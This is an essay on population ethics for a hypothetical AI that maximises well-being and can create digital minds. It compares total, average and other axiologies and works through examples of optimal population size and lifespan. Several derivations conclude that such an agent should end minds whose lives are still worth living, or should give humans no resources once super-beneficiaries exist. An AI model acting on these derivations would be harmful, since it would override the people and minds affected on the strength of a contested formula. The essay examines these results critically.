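# Would an AI that maximises well-being limit the number of minds it creates?

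## The question and the terms it needs

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist and how many. Its usual examples involve humans, such as whether to have another child or how to share life-saving treatment between the young and the old. An AI that aims to maximise well-being and can create conscious minds faces the same kind of choice. It has finite energy and hardware to divide among making more minds, making existing minds better off, and making existing minds last longer.

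Telling the agent to "maximise well-being" doesn't settle the division. If the number of minds is fixed, the outcome with the largest total well-being also has the largest average, because the average is the total divided by that number. If the agent can change the number, the two outcomes can differ, and the agent needs a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes that differ in who exists and how many exist. *Population axiology*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, surveys the candidates and finds a serious objection to every one. It also reports a series of impossibility theorems, which prove that no theory can meet all the conditions on certain lists of attractive conditions. Any formula given to the agent will therefore be contested. The agent also needs to know its constraints, because, as Greaves explains in *Optimum population size*, the axiology supplies the objective and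 the real world supplies the constraints.

For humans, biology settles many of these decisions. A new person takes nine months to produce and years to raise, and no one can buy a second century of life. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious and examine what would change without these limits. A digital mind (a conscious mind that runs on computer hardware) can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run the copy. It does not age, and if its operator deletes it, a fully formed mind can replace it at once. It may also need little energy to run. They consider an energy budget that would sustain one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year. On faster hardware, a digital mind could live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and they take subjective time to be the right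 measure of what a mind gains from living longer. Some digital minds might be super-beneficiaries, which gain far more welfare from a unit of resources than a human does. The agent would then have to choose whether to give an hour of processor time to a mind that has been running for centuries or to one created that morning.

### What "restrict" can mean

The agent might limit how many minds are alive at one time, how many ever live, or whether it creates any new minds at all. These are different policies. Suppose each mind lasts a year. An agent that runs 100 minds at a time for ten years creates 1,000 minds in total, with never more than 100 alive at once. If it instead runs all 1,000 together for one year and then stops, it creates the same total but has ten times as many alive at once.

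Greaves (2017), in *Climate change and optimum population*, calls a shift towards the slower pattern "population spreading". She compares two histories in which each life in one matches a life of the same length in the other, and births happen in the same order, but the intervals between births are longer in one of them after some date. Fewer people are then alive at any given moment, while the number who ever live stays the same. She also uses "reduction" to mean fewer people than there would otherwise be, rather than a fall over time. A world of 8.7 billion people in 2050 counts as a reduction against a projected 9.7 billion, even though 7.3 billion were alive in 2015.

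A ban on new minds limits the number who ever live to those who already exist. A cap on the number alive at one time still lets the agent create any number of minds, provided it ends one for each one it creates. Under this policy, called replacement, the agent spends resources on a new mind after the old one has ended. The alternative is extension, in which the agent spends the same resources on more life for the existing mind.

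Population axiologies rank whole histories, so the population size that directly affects the ranking is the number who ever live. The number alive at one time matters through its effects on welfare, including welfare much later. Greaves points out that the best state of affairs at a single moment can easily not be part of the best history, since people alive at one time can use up resources that later people need.

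An agent might also limit numbers either as a means to another end or because its moral theory directly requires a limit. Crowding and scarcity are reasons of the first kind. Greaves expects average welfare to rise with population at first, because a tiny society cannot support manufacturing or advanced medicine, and to fall later as overcrowding, pollution and shortages set in. An agent that values every happy life would still stop adding minds once the next one would reduce the others' welfare by more than the welfare it would itself enjoy. Shulman and Bostrom give a political example. They imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, and think societies would then probably restrict reproduction, perhaps by quota or by requiring parents to post a bond, because otherwise any welfare system would soon go bankrupt.

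Limits of this sort loosen as resources grow, but a limit that follows from the theory itself would remain even if resources were unlimited. One test for such a limit is to imagine a "mere addition", which is one more mind with a life worth living whose existence makes nobody else worse off. If a theory ranks the result as worse, the limit it implies does not depend on scarcity.

### Welfare, and the minds who have it

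Welfare, or well-being, is how good a life, or part of a life, is for the one living it. Zero welfare is neutral, and a life with welfare above zero is worth living. In *Life Extension versus Replacement*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2008) sets the zero point by comparison with a life that has no good or bad components, which for a hedonist means a life without pleasure or pain.

Lifetime welfare is the welfare of a whole life, and population axiologies take it as input. Adding up the welfare of each year gives lifetime welfare only if every component of welfare has a date. Arrhenius mentions accomplishments and posthumous fame as the standard candidates for components without a date.

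The zero point on the welfare scale matters to theories that rank outcomes by total welfare, but not to those that rank them by average welfare. Adding the same constant to everyone's welfare changes every average by that constant, so the ranking of averages stays the same. But each total changes in proportion to the number of lives, so the ranking of totals can change when outcomes contain different numbers of lives. A theory that adds up welfare therefore can't rank such outcomes until someone specifies which lives are neutral.

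An existing mind is one that is already alive when the agent chooses. A merely possible mind does not exist yet and will exist only if the agent makes certain choices. Some minds are neither, because they do not exist yet but will exist whatever the agent does. The distinction matters because an existing mind that loses welfare ends up worse off than it would have been, whereas a decision not to create a merely possible mind leaves nobody worse off.

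### The main views

Let $n$ be the number of minds who ever live, $u_i$ the lifetime welfare of the $i$-th mind, and $\bar u$ the average lifetime welfare. The last column applies each formula to a mere addition, in which a tenth mind with lifetime welfare 6 joins nine minds with lifetime welfare 16 each, without lowering theirs.

| View | An outcome is better... | Value of an outcome | Effect of the tenth mind |
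|---|---|---|---|
| Total | if and only if it contains more welfare in sum | $\sum u_i = n\bar u$ | +6 |
| Average | if and only if welfare per life is higher | $\bar u$ | −1 |
| Critical-level | if and only if the sum is higher after subtracting a fixed positive level $k$ from each life | $\sum (u_i - k) = n(\bar u - k)$ | −4, with $k = 10$ |
| Prioritarian | if and only if the sum is higher once gains count for more the worse off their recipient is | $\sum f(u_i)$, with $f$ increasing and strictly concave | +2.45, with $f$ the square root |
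| Person-affecting | only if it is better for someone | in one version, $\sum u_i$ over the minds that exist whichever option the agent takes | 0 |
| Suffering-focused | if it contains less suffering, with happiness counting for less or for nothing | in one version, $\sum (h_i - \lambda s_i)$, with happiness $h_i$, suffering $s_i$ and $\lambda > 1$ | −2, with $h = 8$, $s = 2$, $\lambda = 5$ |

The tenth mind has a life worth living in every row, but whether adding it is an improvement depends on the formula. In two rows it also depends on a number that someone has to choose. The critical-level entry would be +1 with $k = 5$, and the suffering-focused entry would be +4 with $\lambda = 2$.

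The total, prioritarian and critical-level views all give each life its own value and add up the values. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call such theories additively separable. The average view isn't one of them. On an additive view, the agent can judge an extra mind by that mind's welfare and its effects on others, but on the average view it also needs to know how well off everyone else is, including minds that are long dead or far away. For example, the same tenth mind would raise the average if the other nine had welfare 4 each.

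Several of these views have variants. Variable-value theories multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. Greaves explains that they therefore behave like the total view when the population is small and like the average view when it is large. Critical-range views replace the single level $k$ with a band of levels. According to *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, adding a life within the band makes the new population incommensurable with the original. Arrhenius credits the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson with a view that combines the critical-level and prioritarian ideas and applies a strictly concave function to welfare.

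"Person-affecting" covers a family of theories with no agreed formula. The table uses necessitarianism, which counts only those who exist under every option. Presentism counts those alive now, and actualism counts those who actually exist at some time. Greaves also describes harm-minimising theories, which add up how far each person who exists falls short of the best life open to them and favour the outcome with the smallest total. Suffering-focused views also vary. The strictest drop $h_i$, so no amount of happiness offsets any suffering.

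### Extension against replacement: the pure case

Arrhenius built a test case for the choice between longer lives and more lives. In outcome A, five billion people, the x-people, live for 100 years, and then another five billion, the y-people, live for 100 years. In outcome B, the x-people live for 200 years and the y-people never exist. Everybody has the same welfare per year, and all the lives are worth living.

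If a 100-year life has lifetime welfare $w$, outcome A contains ten billion lives at $w$ and outcome B contains five billion at $2w$, so total welfare is ten billion times $w$ in both. Five billion people are alive at any moment in both outcomes, so crowding cannot explain a preference for either. B therefore restricts numbers in only two of the three senses: fewer people ever live, and nobody new comes into existence after the first five billion.

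Arrhenius also rules out some other explanations. The welfare figures already include whatever people lose when death frustrates their plans, and whatever happiness they get from having children. He stipulates that the outcomes are equally good in undated goods such as accomplishment. He deliberately leaves longevity as a good in its own right out of the figures, since he wants to investigate its value. The y-people also reach the same yearly welfare as the x-people without the hardware, training or childhood it would take to bring a new mind to the point where its life goes well. That is a large idealisation for humans, but it might be a small one for copied digital minds.

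Many theories satisfy a condition that Arrhenius calls Neutrality, under which two outcomes are equally good, other things being equal, if they have the same total welfare and everyone within each outcome is equally well off. On these theories, A and B are equally good, and a real choice between extension and replacement depends on which policy would produce more welfare. Arrhenius thinks many people believe that extending happy lives is better than creating new ones even when total welfare is the same, and perhaps even when extension produces somewhat less. Anyone who believes this needs a reason other than total welfare.

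### A worked example with 1,000 units

The pure case holds the total constant and varies the length of lives. To see how many minds an agent would create, we need a case in which the total can change. The following case and its numbers are invented for illustration.

An agent has 1,000 units of resources, and 100 minds already exist. A mind that receives $c$ units has welfare $\ln c$, the natural logarithm of $c$. One unit puts a mind at the neutral level, since $\ln 1 = 0$, and anything less makes its life worse than neutral. Ten units give it a welfare of about 2.303. Doubling a mind's share adds about 0.693 to its welfare, however many units it starts with.

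This function has the three features that Greaves describes as standard in economic models of population: more resources always help, each further unit helps less than the one before, and welfare crosses zero at some positive level of consumption. Because of the second feature, an equal split gives the largest total welfare for any given number of minds, since moving a little from a richer mind to a poorer one adds more welfare than it removes. With $N$ minds and equal shares, each has welfare $\ln(1000/N)$. At $N = 1{,}000$ every life is neutral, and beyond that every life is worse than neutral. A different welfare function would give different numbers, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction in which they change.

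The basic form of the example gives every mind a life of the same length, so $\ln c$ can stand for lifetime welfare. Creating a mind requires nothing beyond the units it then receives. A mind that the agent never creates adds no term to the calculation. It does not count as a mind with zero units, for which the logarithm would go to minus infinity.

If the agent creates no new minds and shares the units equally, each of the 100 existing minds has welfare 2.303, for a sum of 230.3. If it creates another 100 and shares the units equally among all 200, each mind gets five units and has welfare 1.609. The sum rises to 321.9, but the average falls, and the combined welfare of the original 100 falls from 230.3 to 160.9.

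## The total view on how many minds to create

On the total view, the agent in the example should create the second 100 minds. The original 100 would lose about 69 in welfare in total, but the new minds would have about 161, and the view gives welfare the same weight whoever has it.

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), drew the same conclusion from utilitarianism in general. A utilitarian aims at the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, and one person's happiness matters only as part of that surplus. If extra people would be happy on the whole, the utilitarian should weigh their happiness against any loss to everyone else. Population should therefore grow past the point where average happiness is highest, and stop where the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is highest. Sidgwick thought many utilitarians had overlooked the difference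 between these two points.

He also counted the pleasure of any sentient being, and held that the value of people's happiness does not depend on when they live. These claims extend the argument from children to digital minds, provided the minds are sentient. His argument also requires life to be good on average, which he inferred from the fact that most people treat death as one of the worst evils. This inference is weaker for a digital mind, because its designer may choose how it reacts to the prospect of deletion.

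The case for the total view rests mostly on impartiality. Its premises are that a happy life is good, that nobody's welfare counts for more because of who they are, and that more good is better than less. An agent that accepts these premises will hold the total view unless it finds a reason to discount minds whose existence depends on its own choice.

In *Utilitarianism*, a blog post on the history of the idea, John Q (2026) objects that Sidgwick asserted his conclusion without really arguing for it. Early utilitarians from Bentham to Mill supported limits on population. On John Q's reading, they counted living people and the children who would actually be born, but not hypothetical people who might raise total well-being. Their support for limits is weaker evidence for this reading than it seems, because they also accepted Malthus's claim that unlimited growth would push most people down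 to subsistence, and a total utilitarian who believed that might support limits too. Chris Bertram replied in the comments that no clear line separates children who will be born from hypothetical ones, since policies affect who is born. An agent that creates minds at will decides for itself which minds will actually exist.

### When to stop adding minds

Let $R$ be the agent's resources, $N$ the number of minds and $c = R/N$ the equal share that each mind gets. Total welfare is

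$$W(N) = N\,u(R/N).$$

One more mind changes this total in two ways. The newcomer has welfare $u(c)$. It also needs a share $c$, which has to come from the others. A mind that gives up a little of its share loses welfare at the rate $u'(c)$ per unit, so the others lose $c\,u'(c)$ between them. The net effect is

$$\frac{dW}{dN} = u(c) - c\,u'(c),$$

and the agent should keep adding minds until this falls to zero, which happens when

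$$u'(c) = \frac{u(c)}{c}.$$

Greaves gives the same rule for a human population with a fixed stock of resources. The left-hand side is the welfare a mind would gain from one more unit of resources, and the right-hand side is the average welfare it gets per unit of its share. Since $N = R/c$, total welfare equals $R \times u(c)/c$. The agent can therefore find the share at which welfare per unit is highest, and then make as many minds as the resources allow at that share.

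In the example, $u(c) = \ln c$ and $u'(c) = 1/c$, so the others' combined loss is always $c \times 1/c = 1$. The agent should keep adding minds as long as each has welfare above 1. Welfare equals 1 when $c = e$, or about 2.72 units.

| Minds | Units each | Welfare each | Total welfare | Welfare of the original 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.30 | 230 | 230 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.61 | 322 | 161 |
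| 368 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 368 | 100 |
| 600 | 1.67 | 0.51 | 307 | 51 |
| 990 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |

So an agent with the total view does limit the number of minds. It stops at about 368, although its budget could keep almost 1,000 above the neutral level. But by then the original 100 have lost more than half their welfare.

The best share per mind is also low for welfare curves other than the logarithm. Greaves calculates that, for the curves economists commonly use, it is about 1.5 to 2.25 times the share at which life is neutral. Anyone who thinks that people in the best population must have many times the neutral share will find this hard to accept, though she doubts that such a requirement is clearly intuitive.

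Minds may also produce resources. If an extra mind adds $m$ units to the common stock, the others give up only $c - m$ units, and the best population is larger. The economist Partha Dasgupta, whom Greaves cites, called the general version of this condition the Meade rule, crediting the reasoning to the economist James Meade. Suppose that every mind in the example, old or new, produced half a unit. The best population would rise from 368 to about 604, each with welfare 0.77. If every mind produced a full unit, the amount a neutral life needs, the total would keep rising as minds were added. Ten thousand minds would have welfare of about 0.095 each and a total of 953, and a million would have about 0.001 each and a total just under 1,000.

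That last case assumes that each additional mind is as productive as the last, however many there are. Greaves describes a model by Dasgupta in which a similar assumption can make unlimited exponential growth the best policy. She calls it completely unrealistic for a finite planet. With diminishing returns, the best path in the same model tends towards a constant population. Digital minds need hardware and energy, so diminishing returns would presumably apply to them too, though perhaps only once there are very many of them.

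### When a few large minds do better

Everything so far assumes that each further unit benefits a mind less than the one before, which might not be true of a digital mind. Suppose a mind needs $F$ units to run, and every unit after that adds 1 to its welfare, without limit. Total welfare is then $R - NF$, so each additional mind lowers the total by $F$, because it runs on units that an existing mind could have enjoyed. With $F = 5$ and 1,000 units, 100 minds have a total of 500, ten minds have 950, and a single mind has 995. Welfare per unit keeps rising as a mind's share grows, so the condition $u'(c) = u(c)/c$ never holds and the best number is one.

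This result depends on both the overhead and the constant returns. If the overhead is zero and returns stay constant, total welfare is 1,000 however many minds there are. If each mind needs five units to run and its welfare is the natural logarithm of its remaining units, total welfare is highest with about 90 minds, each with 11.1 units and a welfare of 1.81. An agent that already ran 100 such minds would create no more.

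Shulman and Bostrom raise the same issue about the size of minds. If welfare grows more slowly than computation as minds get bigger, the largest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds, perhaps no more complex than an insect's. If welfare grows faster than computation, it comes from a few giant ones. They think it would be a strange coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. Even at that size, the human brain looks inefficient, since much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else. So the total view can favour many minds or a single one, depending on how welfare scales with computation, which nobody yet knows.

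### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that it implies what he called the repugnant conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives "barely worth living" (reproduced in Ryberg 2019, *Repugnant Conclusion*).

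The total view implies that a large enough population is better than a smaller, happier one, however low its members' welfare is, as long as it is positive. For example, ten billion people with lifetime welfare of 100 each have a total of one trillion. If each person's welfare is only 0.01, any population above 100 trillion has a larger total.

A fixed budget prevents the agent from reaching a high total by multiplying lives that are barely worth living. In the last row of the table, 990 minds have such lives and their total is 10, far below the 368 that the agent could have had. Greaves, following Michael Huemer, distinguishes the theoretical repugnant conclusion, which is about imaginable populations, from a practical one, which is about populations that someone could really bring about. The total view implies the practical one only under special assumptions about how welfare falls as numbers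 rise. A maximising agent would fill the world with nearly neutral lives only if such assumptions held, as they do when every mind produces its own upkeep.

She suggests that the practical conclusion is arguably harder to accept. But a critic can reply that the enormous population is still better on the total view, and that scarcity only prevents the agent from creating it.

Defenders of the total view have an argument that doesn't assume it, a version of Parfit's "mere addition paradox", shown here with invented numbers. In outcome A, 100 minds have welfare 10 each. In A+, the same 100 have 11 each, and another 9,900 have 0.1 each. A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. In B, all 10,000 minds have welfare 0.3. B seems better than A+, because its total and average are both higher and everyone is equally well off. If both comparisons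 are right, and "better than" is transitive, then B is better than A, even though B is a large population of lives barely worth living. Anyone who rejects this result has to reject one of the comparisons or deny that "better than" is transitive.

Some defenders of the total view, such as the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, accept the conclusion and argue that the intuition against it is unreliable. People are bad at imagining very large numbers, and they may picture a life barely worth living as a miserable one, when by definition it contains more good than bad. The second explanation seems stronger to me, because outcome B causes discomfort with only 10,000 minds.

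Other theories have problems too. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, point to formal proofs that no theory can avoid the repugnant conclusion without giving up some other principle. Arrhenius and Campbell, in *The problem of optimal population size*, list the attempts, which include revising the idea of a life worth living, giving up transitivity, and bringing in equality or desert. Many of these avoid the conclusion but have other counterintuitive results. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, add that the problem arises for every moral theory on which welfare matters at all, not only utilitarianism. This doesn't prove the total view right, but it means the repugnant conclusion alone isn't enough to rule it out.

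John Q instead thinks the impossibility results show that it was a mistake to seek a tightly axiomatic ethics with no limits on its scope. He would return to a utilitarianism for public policy that leaves out hypothetical people. That may work for a government whose population is roughly fixed, but it is less helpful to an agent whose main decision is how many minds to create.

### Super-beneficiaries

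In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters", beings who gain far more from any sacrifice other people make than those people lose. To maximise total welfare, everyone else would have to give the monsters everything. Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but he noted that a very large population, which is not hard to imagine, raises a similar problem.

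Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could become super-beneficiaries by at least nine routes. Four of them matter most here:

- Reproduction. Copying could compress centuries of human population growth into a fraction of a lifetime. If copying continues until a mind's wages only just cover its costs, wages could fall below what a human needs to survive.
- Cost of living. Virtual goods are cheaper than houses and transport, and a digital mind need not suffer from disease, pollution or bad weather.
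- Speed. The subjective time a mind gains is nearly proportional to the extra hardware at first, and gets more expensive near the limits of the technology.
- Hedonic range. A few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal is worth nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and engineers could build minds without that imbalance.

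These routes don't all favour larger numbers. If a neutral life in the example needed a tenth of a unit instead of a whole one, the best population would rise from 368 to about 3,679, each still with welfare 1. If instead every mind got ten times as much welfare from the same share, total welfare would also rise to about 3,679, but the best number of minds would stay at 368, because a newcomer's welfare and the others' loss would both grow tenfold. Greater speed might or might not favour larger numbers, because hardware that runs one mind at double speed could instead run two at normal speed, and the choice between those is partly a question about length of life.

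Now suppose the original 100 minds are humans, and the agent can create minds of either improved kind. A human with ten units has welfare 2.3, but the same ten units would produce about 37 among the new minds. Changing the human's share doesn't close the gap, because a human yields at most 0.37 per unit and the new minds yield ten times that. The total is therefore highest when the humans get nothing. Shulman and Bostrom draw the general conclusion that, on a simple utilitarian view, once super-beneficiaries exist, humans should hand over all resources and perish if they are no longer useful. They themselves prefer a compromise that reserves some resources for humans.

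One response is not to create such minds. Nicholas Agar has argued that humans have a reason to oppose creating beings whose claims would override their own. An agent with the total view can't accept this argument, because it would count the missing welfare of the super-beneficiaries as an enormous loss. Non-utilitarian approaches face difficulties too. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a universal basic income that digital minds can also claim. Equal payments would shrink until no human could live on them, and payments aimed at equal benefits would buy a year of life for a digital mind before a day for a human.

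### Group Prioritarianism

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, assumes that sacrificing humanity would be wrong and looks for a theory that explains why while valuing only welfare. He claims in his abstract that, if we ought to bring about the best outcome, every existing theory of this kind implies that we should give everything to the AI. He tests theories against a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, under which a population gets better when a happy human is replaced by ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times that human's welfare. If each replacement is an improvement, a series of them leads to a world with no humans, which is the best in the series.

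The total and average views both imply the principle, since each replacement raises both total and average welfare. Prioritarianism implies it too, because extra welfare at a high level counts for less but still counts. The critical-level view also implies it, unless the critical level is far above even the super-beneficiaries' welfare. In that case, Hong thinks the view's supporters should favour extinction.

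"Every" is too strong, though. In the body of the paper, Hong writes "almost all" and accepts that strong person-affecting views resist the principle because a replacement makes nobody better off. The strictest suffering-focused view is another exception because it gives happiness no weight, so replacement by super-beneficiaries would be an improvement only if it reduced suffering.

His own theory applies prioritarianism to groups. Let $w_s$ and $w_h$ be the combined welfare of super-beneficiaries and of humans. The value of an outcome is

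$$g(w_s) + g(w_h),$$

where $g$ is increasing and concave, so a gain counts for less when the group already has a lot of welfare. Suppose that super-beneficiaries produce 1,000 times as much welfare per unit as humans. If $g$ is the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of resources. If $g$ is the logarithm, the best division is about half each. The theory does keep humans in existence, but a human share that can be 0.1% or 50% depends almost entirely on a function that someone has to choose. In the 1,000-unit example, 0.1% is a single unit, enough for one human at the neutral level. And because $w_h$ is a group total, nothing in the formula prevents the agent from replacing the existing humans with happier new ones.

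The theory's results depend just as much on how individuals are divided into groups. If each individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes something like the total view. Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in welfare, but he also thinks we need our judgements about which allocations are better to identify them. A reader who doesn't already share his judgement about humans and super-beneficiaries therefore gets little independent support for it.

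Splitting a group creates a further problem. With the square root, one group with welfare 1,000 has value 31.6, while two groups with welfare 500 each have a combined value of 44.7. A society could apparently improve the world by oppressing some of its members slightly, so that they became a separate group. Hong blocks this by making outcomes that contain different groups incomparable. Creating the first super-beneficiaries is then neither better nor worse than not creating them, so the theory doesn't settle whether the agent should create them. Once they exist, the theory implies that letting humanity die out would be worse than keeping some humans. Hong acknowledges that the same rule has the awkward result that forming a group by oppression doesn't make the world worse either.

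He also describes a case with a few rich royals and an astronomical number of poor people whose lives are barely worth living. If $g$ is concave enough and there are enough poor people, adding one royal with a merely acceptable life does more good than doubling the welfare of every poor person. Hong considers a different way of adding up welfare within groups and, failing that, is willing to accept the result for the sake of human survival.

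### How much welfare super-beneficiaries might have

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academic specialists. One question concerned super-beneficiaries, which are minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. Participants were asked to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate what share of all digital minds' welfare would come from super-beneficiaries ten years later. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was 0%.

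Doubters cited technical barriers, the lack of a commercial reason to build such minds, and the possibility that welfare grows more slowly than computing power. Some questioned whether "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Other participants saw no clear upper limit on a digital mind's welfare and thought utilitarians might build such minds on purpose. Some expected an all-or-nothing result, since even a few super-beneficiaries could account for most of the total.

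Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important, so general scepticism about digital minds is unlikely to explain the low median. But their definition is narrower than Shulman and Bostrom's because it requires each mind to have an enormous welfare capacity. This excludes minds with ordinary capacities that are cheap to run and easy to copy. Participants expected much more from large numbers of minds. Their median estimates suggested that digital minds could together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one.

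## The total view on how long each mind should live

In the examples so far, every mind had a life of the same length. An agent that can also choose the length has to decide whether to spend a unit of resources on giving an existing mind another year or on starting a new one. In Arrhenius's pure case, where extending a life and replacing it with a new one produce the same total welfare, the two options are equally good on the total view.

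Real choices will rarely be so evenly balanced. A year late in a long life may be better or worse than a year in a new one. It also takes resources to bring each new mind to the point where its life goes well. An agent with the total view would choose between extension and replacement on the basis of these two factors. Arrhenius expects the effects on welfare to be very hard to estimate, since an extra century of life might change the structure of a society.

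### When a life should end

Suppose a mind costs $F$ units to start and $c$ units a year to run, has welfare $u(t)$ at age $t$, and lives for $T$ years. Its lifetime welfare is

$$U(T) = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt,$$

and its whole life costs $F + cT$ units. A budget of $R$ units therefore pays for $R/(F+cT)$ such lives, and total welfare is

$$R \times \frac{U(T)}{F + cT}.$$

The agent can't change $R$, so it should choose the lifespan that yields the most welfare per unit of cost, with the start-up cost included. One more year for an existing mind adds $u(T)$ and uses $c$ units. Spent on new lives instead, those units would yield the lifetime average. The agent should therefore keep a mind running as long as its current year beats that average, and end its life when the two are equal:

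$$\frac{u(T)}{c} = \frac{U(T)}{F + cT}.$$

Here is an invented example. A mind's welfare starts at 1 a year and falls steadily to zero at age 200, so $u(t) = 1 - t/200$, and running it costs one unit a year. Lifetime welfare is then $T - T^2/400$. Putting this into the rule gives $T^2 + 2FT - 400F = 0$, so

$$T = -F + \sqrt{F^2 + 400F}.$$

The table shows what an agent with 10,000 units should do at different start-up costs. The last column shows what the agent would get if it let each mind run until that mind's welfare reached zero.

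| Start-up cost | Best lifespan in years | Welfare in the final year | Number of lives | Total welfare | Total with 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 124 | 0.38 | 45 | 3,820 | 3,333 |
| 20 | 72 | 0.64 | 109 | 6,417 | 4,545 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.90 | 499 | 9,049 | 4,975 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.99 | 5,000 | 9,900 | 5,000 |

If starting a mind takes a lot of resources, the agent should keep it running for a long time, which spreads those resources over more years and limits how many minds ever live. The best lifespan shrinks towards zero as the resources needed to start a mind become negligible.

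Under this rule, the agent ends lives that are still well worth living. If starting a mind takes 20 units of resources, the agent stops the mind at 72, when its lifetime welfare is about 59. It would have enjoyed another 41 if the agent had let it run to 200. On the total view, that loss counts in full but is outweighed, because the same resources produce more welfare in new lives.

These figures also leave out the effect of a death on everyone else. Suppose each death lowers the surviving minds' welfare by 10 units, through grief or lost expertise. This loss occurs once per life, so it acts much like a higher start-up cost. With $F = 1$, it raises the best lifespan from 19 years to 65.

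Gregory Lewis, in *How much life does a man need?*, applies similar reasoning to humans. He assumes that yearly welfare rises steeply during childhood, peaks, and then slowly declines towards a level above zero. Replacing an old person with a new one adds another childhood but avoids the late decline. If the welfare lost to the decline eventually exceeds the welfare lost to the childhood, even someone who cares only about total welfare shouldn't want lives to go on indefinitely.

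Lewis also uses childhood to answer an objection he calls "Logan's sprint", after a science-fiction story in which people must die young. His argument seems to recommend splitting an 80-year life into billions of lives that last microseconds each. Lewis raises this objection against his own view, which gives priority to the worse off, but the last row of the table moves toward the same result without that priority. He replies that love, children and art are worth far more than anything available to an infant, so a life has to last long enough to reach them. The rule also implies that no life should end before its yearly welfare peaks, because while yearly welfare is rising, the current year is better than the average of the years before it.

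### When fewer, longer lives do better

Everything so far depends on welfare falling at some point. If welfare stays at 1 a year, a life of $T$ years yields $T/(F+T)$ per unit of cost, which keeps rising as $T$ grows. With a start-up cost of 20 and 10,000 units, the agent could run 100 minds for 80 years each, for a total of 8,000. Ten minds running for 980 years each would give 9,800, and one mind running for 9,980 years would give 9,980. So the agent should create as few minds as it can and run them for as long as possible. If welfare rises with age, the case for long lives is even stronger and doesn't depend on a start-up cost. Lewis accepts that flat or rising welfare would make the best lifespan much longer, possibly indefinite.

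With constant welfare and no start-up cost, the total is 10,000 for any lifespan, as in the pure case.

Welfare might also fall and then level off. Suppose it follows the earlier example until it reaches 0.5 at year 100, then stays there permanently. If starting a mind takes 20 units, the agent should still replace each mind at 72, because a series of new lives yields 0.64 per unit and an old mind would eventually yield only 0.5. If starting a mind takes 100 units, a new life yields 0.375 per unit over its first century. Every further year at 0.5 raises that average, so the agent should never replace the mind. The better policy changes at 50 units. The agent therefore needs to know both whether welfare declines and where it settles.

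### Singer's case against a life-extending drug

In the early 1990s the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argued that we should not develop a drug that slows ageing. The philosopher Russell Blackford describes the case in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2009). The drug would have no effect in early life but would slow ageing from middle age onwards, so that people lived to about 150 instead of 75. In their extra years they would be about as healthy as people in their sixties or seventies are now, but somewhat less happy than before, because life may have lost some of its "freshness". Because resources are limited, only half as many people could be born.

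Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* describes a drug that extends life from 75 years to 150. People have a happiness of 5 out of 10 during their first 75 years and 4 during the next 75, so a person who takes the drug gets 675 units of happiness over a lifetime, and a person who doesn't gets 375. But a billion long lives contain 675 billion units, while the two billion short lives that could replace them contain 750 billion. Singer therefore recommended against the drug, even though everyone who took it would have a better life. Blackford replies that benevolence aims at good lives rather than at the largest sum of happiness.

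The calculation leaves out the resources needed to raise and educate each new child, beyond the child's own upkeep, and including them could reverse the result. If they equal 18.75 years of upkeep, the two policies tie. A short life then yields 375 units of happiness for 93.75 years' worth of resources, and a long one yields 675 for 168.75, so both yield 4 units per year's worth. If raising and educating a child takes more than that, the total view favours the drug on Singer's own happiness figures. Schooling and parents' time might well take that much, though this is a guess. The philosopher Mark Walker makes the same point without figures in *Universal Superlongevity*, where he says that the cost of longevity treatment has to be weighed against the cost of raising and educating replacements for the dying.

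The philosopher John Davis, whose argument Reason also describes, defends life extension by counting years of life. He imagines 100 people, of whom 17 want a treatment that would give them each an extra 500 years, while the other 83 prefer ordinary lives of 100 years. The first group has 8,500 years at stake and the second has 8,300, so a ban on the treatment would sacrifice the larger total. But Davis guessed the proportions, and if only 16 people wanted the treatment, the second group would have more years at stake. His count also ignores how good the years are and whether the same resources could have supported someone new, both of which an agent with the total view would need to know.

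Singer later became more sympathetic to long lives. In his column for The Moscow Times, *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?* (2012), he called anti-ageing research a better bet than some areas of medicine that receive far more funding. He still worried about population growth and about a world in which only the rich live long. But he relayed the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey's reply that the treatments would also delay menopause, so women could have children much later and societies would have time to adjust.

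### Does welfare fall with age?

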